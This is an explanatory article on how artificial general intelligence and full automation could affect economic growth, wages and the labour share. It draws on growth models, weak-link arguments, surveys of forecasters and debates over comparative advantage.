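# Economic growth after AGI and the value of human work

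## What does it mean for human work to stay valuable?

The economics of transformative AI is the study of how growth, wages and incomes would change if artificial intelligence (AI) took over most or all of the work people now do. In 1960 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrongly predicted that machines would soon replace all human labour. Economists have only recently begun to model the possibility seriously. The survey *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) describes the extremes their models allow. Wages could fall to almost nothing, be high both in absolute terms and as a share of output, or be very high in absolute terms but make up roughly zero percent of output.

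That last case sounds odd at first, but much of the argument about human work depends on it. A few basic ideas about pay help explain how it could happen.

### What sets a wage

A production function is a rule that gives the output an economy or a single firm gets from its inputs. The simplest version is Y = F(K, L), where Y is output, L is labour and K is capital, which here means equipment such as ovens, computers and robots, not money. An input's marginal product is the extra output from one more unit of it. If four bakers make 400 loaves a day and a fifth would bring the total to 450, the fifth baker's marginal product is 50 loaves a day, ignoring flour and rent.

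Competition pushes the wage towards that figure. If the bakery pays a baker the worth of 30 loaves a day, a rival with the same ovens can offer 35 and still gain 15, and another can offer more. The bidding stops near 50, because beyond that a baker costs more than they add. All five earn 50, since the bakery would lose the same 50 loaves whichever of them left. Real employers often have some power to pay less. In a forum post on full automation and wages, Trammell argues that this makes no essential difference as long as the wage stays within some fraction of the marginal product, because whatever changes the marginal product still changes the wage.

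The five bakers take home 250 of the 450 loaves, about 56%. This is the labour share, the fraction of total income paid as wages. The other 200 loaves go to whoever owns the ovens.

Now suppose the owner opens a second bakery with identical ovens and another five bakers, and output doubles to 900. Economists call this constant returns to scale, which means that multiplying all the counted inputs by some number multiplies output by the same number. If the owner instead added bakers without adding ovens, each new baker would add less than the one before. Trammell and Korinek defend the assumption of constant returns for the whole economy by imagining a second earth. Doubling the planet, with all its labour and capital, would presumably double output too.

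If the number of people and machines on earth doubles, they must still share the same land, which is a fixed factor, an input whose supply investment cannot increase. Output may then less than double, which is called decreasing returns to scale. But a larger population can also specialise more, which works in the opposite direction. Trammell thinks both forces are weak at present, because the owners of natural resources receive a fairly small share of output, and because similar countries do not produce much more when they open their borders to trade with each other. He limits this claim to economies not too different from today's.

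The effect of more machines on how income is split between workers and owners depends on how easily machines can substitute for labor. Two inputs are gross complements if a growing supply of one eventually lowers its own share of income. Food and other goods are gross complements in household budgets, because people spent a larger part of their incomes on food when it was much scarcer. Two inputs are gross substitutes if a growing supply of one raises its own share. After the Industrial Revolution made factory goods plentiful, their share rose relative to that of handmade goods. Both examples come from Trammell and Korinek.

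The elasticity of substitution distinguishes the two. If it is 0.5, a 1% rise in the relative supply of an input cuts its relative price by about 2%, so its owners get a smaller share of the total. If it is 2, the price falls by only about 0.5%, and their share grows. If it is exactly one, the shares do not change. Perfect substitutes are the limiting case, in which one input replaces the other at a fixed rate however much there is of each. If a robot always did the work of exactly two warehouse workers, it would be a perfect substitute for them, and a firm would choose whichever was cheaper, the robot or the two workers.

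Capital and labour are gross complements today, or on the border between complements and substitutes. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a later and more technical review, puts the elasticity of substitution between them at no more than one. Factories produce very little with few people to run them, so adding factories alone cannot keep output growing. AI that made capital a gross substitute for labour would remove that limit, and labour's share of income would fall towards zero as machines multiplied, though wages would not necessarily fall too.

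### Four questions in one

People who ask whether human work will keep its value may have any of these in mind:

- Can people find paid work at all? Growth models often leave this out. Trammell and Korinek assume through most of their survey that everyone has a job, and add that a steep fall in the wage may in reality show up as mass unemployment, because many people will not work for very low pay.
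- What does an hour of work buy? This is the real wage, pay measured in goods and services.
- How much of all income goes to workers? This is the labour share.
- Does the work pay enough to live on? The test here is the subsistence wage, the lowest wage on which a person can stay alive.

Human work can stay valuable in one sense and not in another. Everyone could have a job that pays too little to live on. Halving real wages would be a disaster for most households in a rich country, but many of them would still be well above subsistence. The subsistence wage can also rise if food or housing becomes more expensive, even while everything else gets cheaper. And people who own shares or receive public transfers can live well on low wages, so knowing what happens to jobs and wages would not be enough to determine living standards.

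People most often confuse the real wage with the labour share, but simple arithmetic is enough to tell them apart. Total wages equal output multiplied by the labour share. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays 60 in wages. Output then grows to 10,000, with the same number of people working the same hours.

| | Output | Labour share | Total wages | Change in wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 60% | 60 | |
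| After, if the share falls to 1% | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | up by two thirds |
| After, if the share falls to 0.3% | 10,000 | 0.3% | 30 | down by half |

Since output has grown a hundredfold, the break-even share is a hundredth of 60%, or 0.6%. The labour share collapses in both cases, and capital owners' income rises from 40 to 9,900 in the first and 9,970 in the second. But an hour of work buys two thirds more than it used to in the first case, and half as much in the second. Trammell observes that in almost any economic model, full automation greatly raises output and greatly lowers the labour share. Those two results don't determine whether wages rise or fall.

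A milder version of this has already happened in the United States, where the labour share fell from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling share raised wages, accounting for about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. Their explanation is that automation reduced labour's share of income but raised output per worker by more than enough to make up for it. The estimate assumes a competitive economy. If the share fell because powerful firms kept more for themselves, as some economists believe, then the fall reduced wages. The finding also doesn't apply to a labour share near zero. In the same model, if capital per worker stays fixed, wages peak at a certain labour share and decline below it. For wages to hold up as the share approaches zero, the stock of machines has to keep growing.

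*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) works out an extreme scenario, to which it attaches no probability, in which AI raises output in 2030 to 32% above what it would otherwise have been, while the labour share falls from 60% to 45%. If the share would otherwise have stayed at 60%, total wages would be almost the same as without AI, because 45% of 132 is 59.4 and 60% of 100 is 60. In the calibrated model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), output also grows faster than pay, but the wage itself still rises.

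### What a machine can do and what it pays to have it do

Economists use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, in a narrow and a wide sense. For Trammell and Korinek, AGI can perform all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans, which leaves out plumbing and nursing. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, includes physical work, assuming that computer systems can control whatever machinery a job requires. He treats AGI as a recipe for turning compute, the computing capacity available to run AI systems, into any kind of useful work. For wages in general, what matters is the wide sense, in which AI can do every kind of paid work people do, with robots where needed.

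Full automation is a stronger condition because it also involves cost. Trammell defines it as a state in which AI and robots can produce everything people like to consume without human help, using inputs that cost less, at today's prices, than people now earn for their part in producing the same things. If a worker earns $4 today for sewing a shirt, machines must be able to sew it using less than $4 of electricity and other inputs at today's prices. They must also be able to make more machines, or a shortage of people to build them would limit growth.

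The word "currently" matters because prices may change. Once electricity can power machines that do any job, it becomes far more useful, and buyers may bid up its price. Machines that are cheaper than people for every job at today's prices may not remain so once prices change.

AGI by itself is compatible with a good deal of human employment, because a machine that can do a job may still cost more than a person. If a machine can tend a garden as well as any gardener, but an hour of its work takes $40 of compute, power and equipment while the gardener charges $25, the gardener keeps the job. Restrepo calls this distinction "Feasible vs Realized": AGI makes it feasible to do all work with compute, but it may still be better to leave some tasks to people and use the compute elsewhere. The relevant cost is the opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of a resource. If the computers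 that could tend the garden could instead design a medicine worth far more, gardening is an expensive use of them, even if it takes little electricity. Korinek and colleagues apply the same rule in their scenarios, assigning each piece of work to labour or capital, whichever does it at lower cost.

A mild form of this is already visible. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026), which compares AI models on professional tasks, notes that many tasks do not justify the price of Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on sale.

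Work that machines can already do may become worth automating because the machines get cheaper. Trammell and Korinek point out that this can also happen because wages rise. In their model, a robot costs a fixed amount of output, while general technical progress makes an additional worker, human or robotic, more valuable every year. Suppose a machine costs eight times as much as the worker it could replace. If wages grow at 2% a year, roughly the long-run rate in rich countries, they double about every 35 years, and the machine breaks even after a little over a century without any improvement. Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation will probably come at some point as long as machines that can do all work are possible at some price. The argument assumes that wages keep growing until then and that the cost of the machine doesn't grow with them.

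AI in late 2026 does a growing share of cognitive work but is still well short of this state. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional did. The best score rose from 2.5% at the index's launch to 15.8% in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, though Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) warns against reading that figure as a share of the world's jobs. The same month, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) found that none of six models met the standard that the research organisation Epoch AI sets for its employees. Robots are improving quickly too, but Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) lists most real-robot tasks as unsolved. Nobody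 has yet observed wages in a fully automated economy, so its economics is mostly theory.

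## How fast could the economy grow once machines can do the work?

Average income in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. Electricity, engines, antibiotics, computers and the internet all spread during that time without changing the long-run rate, according to a journal article by the economist Charles Jones, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). Machines that could do every job might change that rate, because the earlier inventions all still needed people to work with them.

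### Machines that build machines

A country can get more ovens by investing, but it can't get more bakers that way. With a fixed workforce, each extra oven adds less bread than the last, while the cost of replacing worn-out ovens rises in proportion to their number. Suppose the country invests 20% of its output each year and loses 5% of its capital to wear. Once its capital is worth four years of output, all of its investment goes to replacing what wears out, and growth stops. Investing a larger share would let output rise further before growth stopped, but it would still stop. After that, output per person grows only if technology improves, and so far technology has depended on human researchers.

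In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell describes capital that reproduces without human help. Its yearly growth follows a single equation:

change in K = sAK − δK

K is the stock of machines, assumed for simplicity to be all robots. The robots spend a share s of their time building more robots, and a fraction δ of them wear out each year. A is the number of new robots one robot could build in a year if it did nothing else.

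If an economy starts with 1,000 robots, and s = 0.5, A = 0.5 and δ = 10%, then 500 of them build new robots. Each builder makes half a robot a year, which adds 250. Over the same year 100 robots wear out, leaving 1,150. The stock keeps growing by 15% a year because the new robots can build too, so it doubles in about five years and is 33 times as large after 25. Returns don't diminish, because adding robots doesn't require adding scarce human workers to run them.

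The result is very sensitive to A, which nobody can yet measure. If a robot could build a complete copy of itself in a year, the stock of robots would grow by 40% a year and double in about two years. If the copy took five years, new robots would only replace those that wore out, and there would be no growth. The equation also assumes that land, energy and minerals never run short.

### Adding machine-run research

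The robots considered so far only make more robots. Trammell and Korinek describe such capital as able to "self-replicate", and distinguish it from capital that can "self-improve" because AI also does the research.

In Restrepo's model of research done by AI, output depends on the amount of compute and on the level of technology, which multiplies what the compute produces. Technology improves faster when more research goes into it, but ideas get harder to find as technology advances. A number called β measures how much harder. If β is 3, once technology has doubled, it takes eight times as much research (2 × 2 × 2) to keep it improving at the same percentage rate. Korinek and colleagues use a value equivalent to about 2.9, based on earlier estimates for the American economy.

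When only people do research, long-run technological progress depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. If it grows by 1% a year and β is 3, technology can improve by only a third of a percent a year in the long run. Once AI can do all the research, compute takes the place of researchers. If compute grows by 15% a year, with β still at 3, technology growth settles at 5% a year, because at that rate new ideas get harder to find by about 15% a year, which matches the growth in compute. Output gains from both the extra compute and the better technology, so it grows by about 20% a year. Restrepo's general formula for output growth is g(1 + 1/β), where g is the growth rate of compute. With β = 1, the same growth in compute would raise output by 30% a year.

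This growth could continue even if the population shrank. It also depends on how compute is divided between research and production. With the same numbers, using all of it for production gives 15% growth, and using it all for research gives 5%. Only a mixture gives the full 20%. If people discount the future by 2% a year and value every doubling of their consumption equally, Restrepo's formula assigns about 23% of compute to science in the long run, and more early on if science starts out behind.

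Growth of 20% a year would be far beyond anything in history, but in Restrepo's model it would stay at 20% rather than accelerate. He assumes that compute grows at a fixed rate, as in some versions of Moore's law, the long-running trend of cheaper computing. Better technology makes each chip more productive, but it doesn't make the number of chips grow faster. Economic growth could therefore keep accelerating only if the supply of compute grew faster and faster too.

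### What would make growth explode

Economists call growth explosive when the growth rate keeps rising. In many models of explosive growth, output becomes infinite on a particular date, known as a singularity. No real economy could produce infinite output, so the model must stop applying by that date. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted such a curve to two thousand years of world population, as *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts. Their curve became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow in the late 1960s, and the date has now passed.

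Growth can explode if research improves the robots in Trammell's equation. At A = 0.5, the number of robots grows by 15% a year. If research doubles A to 1, that rate rises to 40%, and doubling A again raises it to 90%. The larger stock of robots can do more research, which raises A further. Restrepo leaves out this loop by fixing the growth rate of compute.

A similar loop could run through software alone, with no new chips. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* examines a model in which the growth rate of software quality S is proportional to E^λ / S^β. E is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort helps when researchers may duplicate each other's work, and β measures how much harder improvements become as software gets better. Once AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to S, so the growth rate is proportional to S^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement speeds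 up the next. For example, if λ = 1 and β = 0.5, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by about 41%, but if β = 3, the growth rate falls as software improves.

According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), progress accelerates when doubling research effort more than doubles the effective compute that supplies automated researchers. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* gives a version of this condition for the whole economy, in which each dollar spent on running AI must eventually produce more than a dollar of output.

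It is uncertain whether real research would pass this test. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the probability that better software alone could sustain acceleration at about 50%. It gives about 65% for AI that improves chip technology and 80% for AI that expands chip production. These figures are judgements about progress in AI, and the rest of the economy might follow only slowly.

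*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines two feedback loops: advances in one field of research help other fields, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. This result depends on the feedback being strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

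### Weak links

The main reason to expect slower growth is that production needs many different tasks, and the ones that improve least limit overall growth. In 2019 Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this idea to AI. They found that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas, but that a few tasks resistant to improvement could prevent it. Economists call this problem Baumol's cost disease. As other things get cheaper, people spend a growing part of their income on the things that have not become more efficient to produce.

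Charles Jones calls the tasks that resist automation weak links. A faulty rubber seal was enough to destroy the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, however good its other parts were. He also notes that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate how much weak links matter. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces in a year. Output is then multiplied by

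(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, here between tasks. Software is about 2% of American GDP. With σ = 0.5, an infinite supply of it would make the country only 2% richer. Cognitive labour accounts for about a third of GDP, and with σ = 0.3, infinite productivity in all of it would raise output by less than a fifth. Jones's journal article arrives at 19% for a case in which cognitive labour supplies half of all inputs, as Conversable Economist reports.

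These numbers are small because σ is low. For cognitive labour, the gain is 50% if σ is 0.5 and 238% if σ is 0.75, and it grows without limit as σ approaches one. Jones and Tonetti infer their value from evidence on how easily capital replaces labour. Korinek and colleagues choose 0.5 and note that published estimates range from below one to above one.

Suppose machines became infinitely good at 95% of tasks but could never do the remaining 5%, such as running a kindergarten class or helping a confused patient with dementia through the night. With σ = 0.3, the economy would be about 3.6 times as large as before, according to the formula. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people improve at the last 5%, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

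This result assumes that every task is essential. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which must expand for growth to continue, from supplementary work, which can stay fixed without holding growth back. Energy, food and logistics are among his examples of likely bottlenecks, while arts, crafts and hospitality may be supplementary. If only people can do a bottleneck task, growth slows as Jones and Tonetti describe. If the tasks left to people are all supplementary, such as playing football, the economy can grow as fast as its compute does.

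Jones and Tonetti also simulate what happens as automation spreads and speeds up research, which speeds up automation further. When they base the model on the history of American private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. For about 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether machines will eventually be able to do every task or whether some will always need people. Yet in their central case, growth keeps rising towards 19% a year in the very long run.

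They then let machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, about twice the usual American rate, and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. In a newer run, in the slides of Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), growth climbs to 13%. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) gives 2040 as the date for that level.

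The historical calibration rests on weak data. Nobody has records of which tasks machines took over in which year, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT for estimates, which they call a "heroic measurement". From these they infer that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation was really half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum lead drops to 0.1 points, and their approximate formula gives long-run growth in the low single digits instead of 19%.

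Critics object that the simulations automate the remaining tasks too slowly. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, on the view that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Jones agrees that growth can accelerate once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, but thinks the need to automate them first will delay the large gains. Full automation means that no task in production needs a person, so weak links in human work mostly affect how long it takes to reach that point. Other scarce inputs could still slow growth afterwards.

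### Scenarios and surveys

Korinek and colleagues published their extreme scenario in September 2026 together with two milder ones, all for the United States.

| Scenario for 2030 | Share of all tasks done with AI | Productivity gain on those tasks | GDP compared with no AI | GDP growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 35% | 1.6% higher | 2.4% |
| Substantial | 12% | 57% | 8.3% higher | 5.4% |
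| Extreme | 30% | more than 100% | 32.4% higher | 15.4% |

Without AI, GDP in their model grows by 2% a year. In August 2026 they also surveyed 10,980 American adults about their expectations for AI. When the model uses the median expectations from the survey, its results are close to those of the substantial scenario.

Even the extreme scenario is far from full automation, since AI does about half of cognitive work and robots make no rapid progress. Almost none of its growth comes from faster research. In the model, research spending rises only in proportion to GDP and new ideas take decades to have their full effect, so by 2030 the stock of ideas is 0.6% larger than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues say this effect on innovation is probably a lower bound, because they left out some of the feedback between research and automation.

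Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) presents a model for longer-run questions. It is an integrated assessment model, a type best known from climate research, and combines a technical model with an economic one. GATE links investment in compute, better algorithms and the spread of automation to output. Anyone can change its assumptions in an online version, so its projections are only as reliable as the settings a user chooses. Korinek and colleagues compare their extreme scenario with GATE and other models of AGI-driven acceleration.

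Most economists expect much less. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI specialists, forecasters with strong track records and the public about the American economy. The respondents, who answered between October 2025 and February 2026, included 69 economists and 52 AI experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title. The median forecast in every group was 2.5% annual growth. Official and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% over the medium run and 1.7% over the long run.

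The survey also described a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and works as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Economists who assumed this scenario still expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050. A robot economy growing by 15% a year would double four times between 2030 and 2050.

Several things could explain the gap. Respondents had to consider that regulation, social norms and practical difficulties might delay the use of AI. If AI can do only "most tasks", the remaining tasks are also weak links that can limit growth. Economists explained their main forecasts partly by citing historical growth rates, which come from periods when machines never replaced labour altogether. Their answers varied much more when they assumed rapid progress. Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree mainly about how very capable AI would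 affect the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive.

Published estimates of AI's effect on growth vary widely. According to Karger and colleagues, Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. Erdil and Besiroglu gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI becomes able to replace human labour broadly. The two estimates are compatible because Acemoglu considered only the tasks that AI could realistically take over within about ten years.

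### When GDP stops being a good measure

All of these figures treat GDP or output as a single quantity. In the Forethought essay, Trammell calls output an "awkward chimera" because it adds together goods whose quantities and prices may move in completely different ways. This does little harm while the economy changes slowly, but it could become a serious problem if machines introduce a huge number of new products.

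Real GDP growth is roughly the average growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by its share of spending. If a new kind of entertainment accounts for 0.1% of spending, and its quantity doubles every year while its price halves, its share of spending stays the same. After ten years people consume about a thousand times as much of it, but it has never added more than 0.1 percentage points to annual growth.

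GDP also misses much of the benefit people get from a new good when it first becomes available. A product enters the statistics while its sales are still small, and growth figures count only the changes after that. A medicine that cured Alzheimer's disease might soon cost very little and add almost nothing to GDP. Conversable Economist suggests that the health gains from AI research could matter more for human well-being than its effect on growth.

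Measured growth could even slow down while machines multiply. Suppose people came to spend 99% of their income on a fixed quantity of things that only other people can provide, and the remaining 1% on machine-made goods. If the output of those goods grew by 15% a year, GDP would grow by 0.15% a year.

Other measures have similar problems. Statisticians could divide future income by the future cost of everything people buy today, but the items whose prices had fallen most slowly would dominate the result. They could also value future goods at today's prices, but many of those goods have no price today. Measured growth might therefore be 3% whether the economy had barely changed or changed beyond recognition.

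We could measure growth perfectly and still not know what would happen to pay. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, output grows by 15.4% in 2030, yet cognitive workers earn 11.5% less than they would have without AI, while wages in all other occupations are about a third higher. Trammell's equation for machines that build machines has no term for labour, so the stock of robots grows by 15% a year whether an hour's wage buys ten times as much as it does today or almost nothing.

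## Does comparative advantage guarantee people well-paid work?

A common argument that people will keep good jobs, however capable machines become, relies on comparative advantage, a result from the theory of international trade. Economists have known the result for two centuries, and few dispute it. But it concerns who should do which job, and people often use it to predict what the jobs will pay, which it doesn't determine.

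### Cloth and wine

In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), the English economist David Ricardo imagined England and Portugal each making cloth and wine. In England, a certain amount of cloth takes 100 men a year to make, and a certain amount of wine takes 120. In Portugal, the same cloth takes 90 men and the same wine takes 80. Portugal needs fewer men to make either, but it still gains by making wine and buying its cloth from England.

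Suppose the two countries swap one batch of cloth for one batch of wine. England uses 100 men to make the cloth, and gets wine that would have taken 120 of its own men to make. Portugal uses 80 men to make the wine, and gets cloth that would have taken 90. If each country wants one batch of each good, the two need 390 men in total without trade and 360 with it.

The reason is opportunity cost. England gives up 1.2 batches of cloth to make a batch of wine, because the 120 men needed could have made that much cloth instead. Portugal gives up only about 0.9. Portugal therefore has the comparative advantage in wine, meaning that it gives up less of other things to make it. England has the comparative advantage in cloth, although it is worse at making cloth than Portugal. Someone who is worse at everything still has a comparative advantage in something, unless they are worse by exactly the same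 factor at every task.

Ricardo's principle proves that both sides can do better with trade than without it, but they needn't do equally well. In his example, England trades the product of 100 Englishmen's work for the product of 80 Portuguese men's work, so a year of English work buys only four fifths of a year of Portuguese work.

The example also depends on capital staying in place. Ricardo thought that English capitalists, and consumers in both countries, would do even better if Portugal made both goods and England's cloth-making capital and workers moved there. He expected most of them to stay, because owners worry about property they can't watch over and people dislike leaving home. He saw no such barrier within one country. If profits were higher in Yorkshire than in London, capital would soon move to Yorkshire. People and AI systems will work in the same economy, where investors can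 shift money, land and electricity from one to the other.

### Why scarce compute could leave work for people

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist and blogger Noah Smith (2024) applies comparative advantage to machines that are better than people at every task. He starts with a textbook example of a venture capitalist who hires a secretary even though he types faster than the secretary does, because typing would take time away from deals.

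This works because there is only one of him. Anyone with enough chips can run more copies of an AI, so for the argument to apply to AI, something else has to be scarce. Smith suggests compute. The world has a finite amount of it at any given time, however much it builds, and human brains and muscles don't use any.

He illustrates this with made-up numbers. A certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value by running an AI doctor for a one-hour appointment, while a human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. But the same compute could produce $2,000 by running an AI electrical engineer, so using it for the appointment produces $1,000 less value.

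The human doctor would produce much less in any other job. Smith gives no figure, so suppose she could do $20 worth of engineering in an hour. If she sees the patient and the AI does the engineering, they produce $2,200 together. If they swap jobs, they produce $1,020. She should be the doctor, even though the AI is five times better at medicine.

Smith thinks such work could pay very well. If AI raised output per person to $10 million a year, he expects rich people would happily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. His claim is about jobs and real wages, and he accepts that labour's share of income could fall a long way, with most people getting a small raise while a few owners of AI infrastructure become richer than anyone in history.

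### When compute gets cheap

The human doctor keeps her patients because somebody else will pay $2,000 for the compute. As compute becomes more plentiful, engineering projects worth that much may run out, and owners of compute will then have to accept lower offers.

Suppose the compute for one AI appointment rents for $50. An AI appointment is worth five human ones, so patients can buy the equivalent of a human appointment for $10, and a human doctor can't charge more than that. In any job, the most a person can charge for an hour is the rent of the compute divided by the number of human hours it takes to match the AI's output. In engineering that number is 100, because the AI produces $2,000 of value and the human $20.

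| Rent of the compute | Most she can charge per hour as a doctor | Most she can charge per hour as an engineer |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $200 | $20 |
| $1,000 | $200 | $10 |
| $500 | $100 | $5 |
| $50 | $10 | $0.50 |

At a rent of $2,000, competition from the AI would allow the doctor to charge $400, but patients value her appointment at only $200. She always earns more as a doctor than as an engineer, so medicine remains her comparative advantage, but by the last row she no longer earns enough from it to live on.

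Even $10 may be too high, because patients may not be willing to sit through five human appointments instead of one with the AI. A patient with time for only one appointment would gain $950 by seeing the AI, and at most $200 by seeing a human doctor who worked for free.

Whether $10 an hour is a bad wage also depends on other prices. A commenter on *Why I'm worried about job loss*, a 2026 forum essay, argues that the things people buy will probably get cheaper too, and that the outcome depends on whether wages or prices fall faster. Between the first row and the last, the rent of compute falls to a fortieth of its original level. If all other prices fell as far, $10 would buy what $400 used to buy, and the doctor's real wage would have doubled. If food and housing cost as much as before, her real wage would have fallen by 95%.

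Smith is right that comparative advantage never disappears, but pay can collapse anyway. He argues that comparative advantage will matter however plentiful compute becomes, because a richer society would keep bidding up the price of AI's best uses. But he also cites a formal model in which wages fall suddenly, though not to zero, when machines take over the last task.

### A limit that applies only to machines

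When Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he explained that he had only called it possible that there would always be good jobs, though many readers thought he was promising it. He wrote that good jobs would remain if something limited the total amount of AI without also limiting people, such as a shortage of compute or restrictions on the energy and land that data centres can use.

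A shortage of chips doesn't directly harm people, because they don't need chips to live. A shortage of energy can, because people and AI both need energy, and the owners of AI may be able to pay more for it. Smith therefore favours laws to keep data centres from using too much of the energy and land that people need to live, though perhaps not the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders wants. People keep their jobs as long as land and energy don't all go to data centres, much as Ricardo's English cloth-makers keep theirs as long as England's capital doesn't move to Portugal.

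Compute might stay scarce even without such laws. As evidence, Smith cites Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Since energy prices haven't changed much, he concludes that other bottlenecks must be making compute expensive to produce.

In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, an email exchange from March 2024, the blogger Steve Newman doubted that this would last. He asked why someone who cared only about wealth wouldn't put every spare resource into making more chips. A farm robot could clear land for a chip factory, solar panels could replace crops, and the electricity that lights homes could power the construction. If the newest kind of factory became too expensive, the world could keep building the previous kind. Smith agreed with this last point. He said he didn't know whether making more compute would become the overriding priority in the long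 run, because that depends on technology.

Smith and Newman then agreed on a summary. If there is a natural limit on how efficiently the world can make more AI, people should have plenty of work. A legal limit, such as a cap on energy for data centres, would have the same effect. Governments could also share out the wealth, for instance by nationalising natural resources, and then people might not have jobs but wouldn't need them. If none of this happens, a large part of the population could become very poor. Smith added that this would also require AI to replace human skills of every kind. Newman doesn't expect a serious natural limit. Whether there will be one depends on how hard it is to make chips, which Ricardo's principle doesn't address.

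### No floor under wages

Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that comparative advantage is compatible with any wage, including one too low to buy enough food. He thinks it matters little whether jobs exist, because anyone can find work if they will work for almost nothing. *On Comparative Advantage & AGI*, a forum post, adds that such low pay already exists: about 20% of people in Africa are undernourished and a billion cannot afford a healthy diet, although all of them have a comparative advantage in something.

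In *What will remain for people to do*, the economist Daniel Susskind reaches the same view from models of automation, which have the same mathematical structure as models of trade. The models arrange all tasks in a line and divide it at a cut-off, with machines doing the tasks on one side and people doing the rest. The position of the cut-off depends partly on cost, so people may still have tasks when machines are better at all of them.

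The pay for those tasks varies from model to model. In Susskind's earlier work, people crowd into a shrinking set of tasks until wages fall to zero. He describes a model by Acemoglu and Restrepo as more optimistic, but only if the economy keeps creating new tasks in which people have the comparative advantage. He concludes that no economic law guarantees enough demand to keep everyone in well-paid work.

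Some writers use "comparative advantage" more loosely. David Oks, whom *Why I'm worried about job loss* quotes and criticises, asks whether adding a person to a production process could improve its output at all. Today it often does, because people have judgement and knowledge of their workplace that AI lacks. Adding a person would stop helping once AI had everything that person could contribute. Even before then, the essay argues, a few experienced people could keep valuable roles while the many people below them lost theirs.

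The best answer to Barnett is that people could, in principle, go back to trading only with each other. Restrepo imagines sending a representative group of workers to a zone without AGI, where they produce things as people did before. Because he assumes constant returns to scale, they would produce as much per person there as they used to earn. Competitive markets already put workers where they add most to output, so moving them to the zone can't raise the total. Their average earnings outside the zone must therefore be at least as high as workers' average earnings before AGI. Ricardo also compared trade with no trade, and here the comparison does set a minimum for average wages.

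But the floor applies only to the average wage, so doctors' wages could fall while other workers' wages rise. The argument also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. People in a real zone would need land and energy, and they would have to match what AI companies would pay for them. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails in that case, though he expects AGI to help expand the supply of both.

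This also helps explain when the $10 doctor would be poor. If machines can farm cheaply and competition keeps profits low, food can stay expensive only if something machines can't supply cheaply, such as land, has become more expensive.

### A very large trading partner

Restrepo considers it a misunderstanding to conclude from Ricardo's two-country example that AI will take some kinds of work and leave the rest to people. In the example, only one country has to specialise. If the other is large enough, it makes both goods, and its own costs set their relative price.

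Restrepo uses the example of bread and wine in *We Wont Be Missed*, the slides for his paper. Suppose AI makes all the bread and people make all the wine. As compute grows, the supply of bread grows, but the supply of wine stays the same. Eventually it makes sense to use some of the compute for wine. The same is true of all bottleneck work, so only supplementary work may stay entirely with people.

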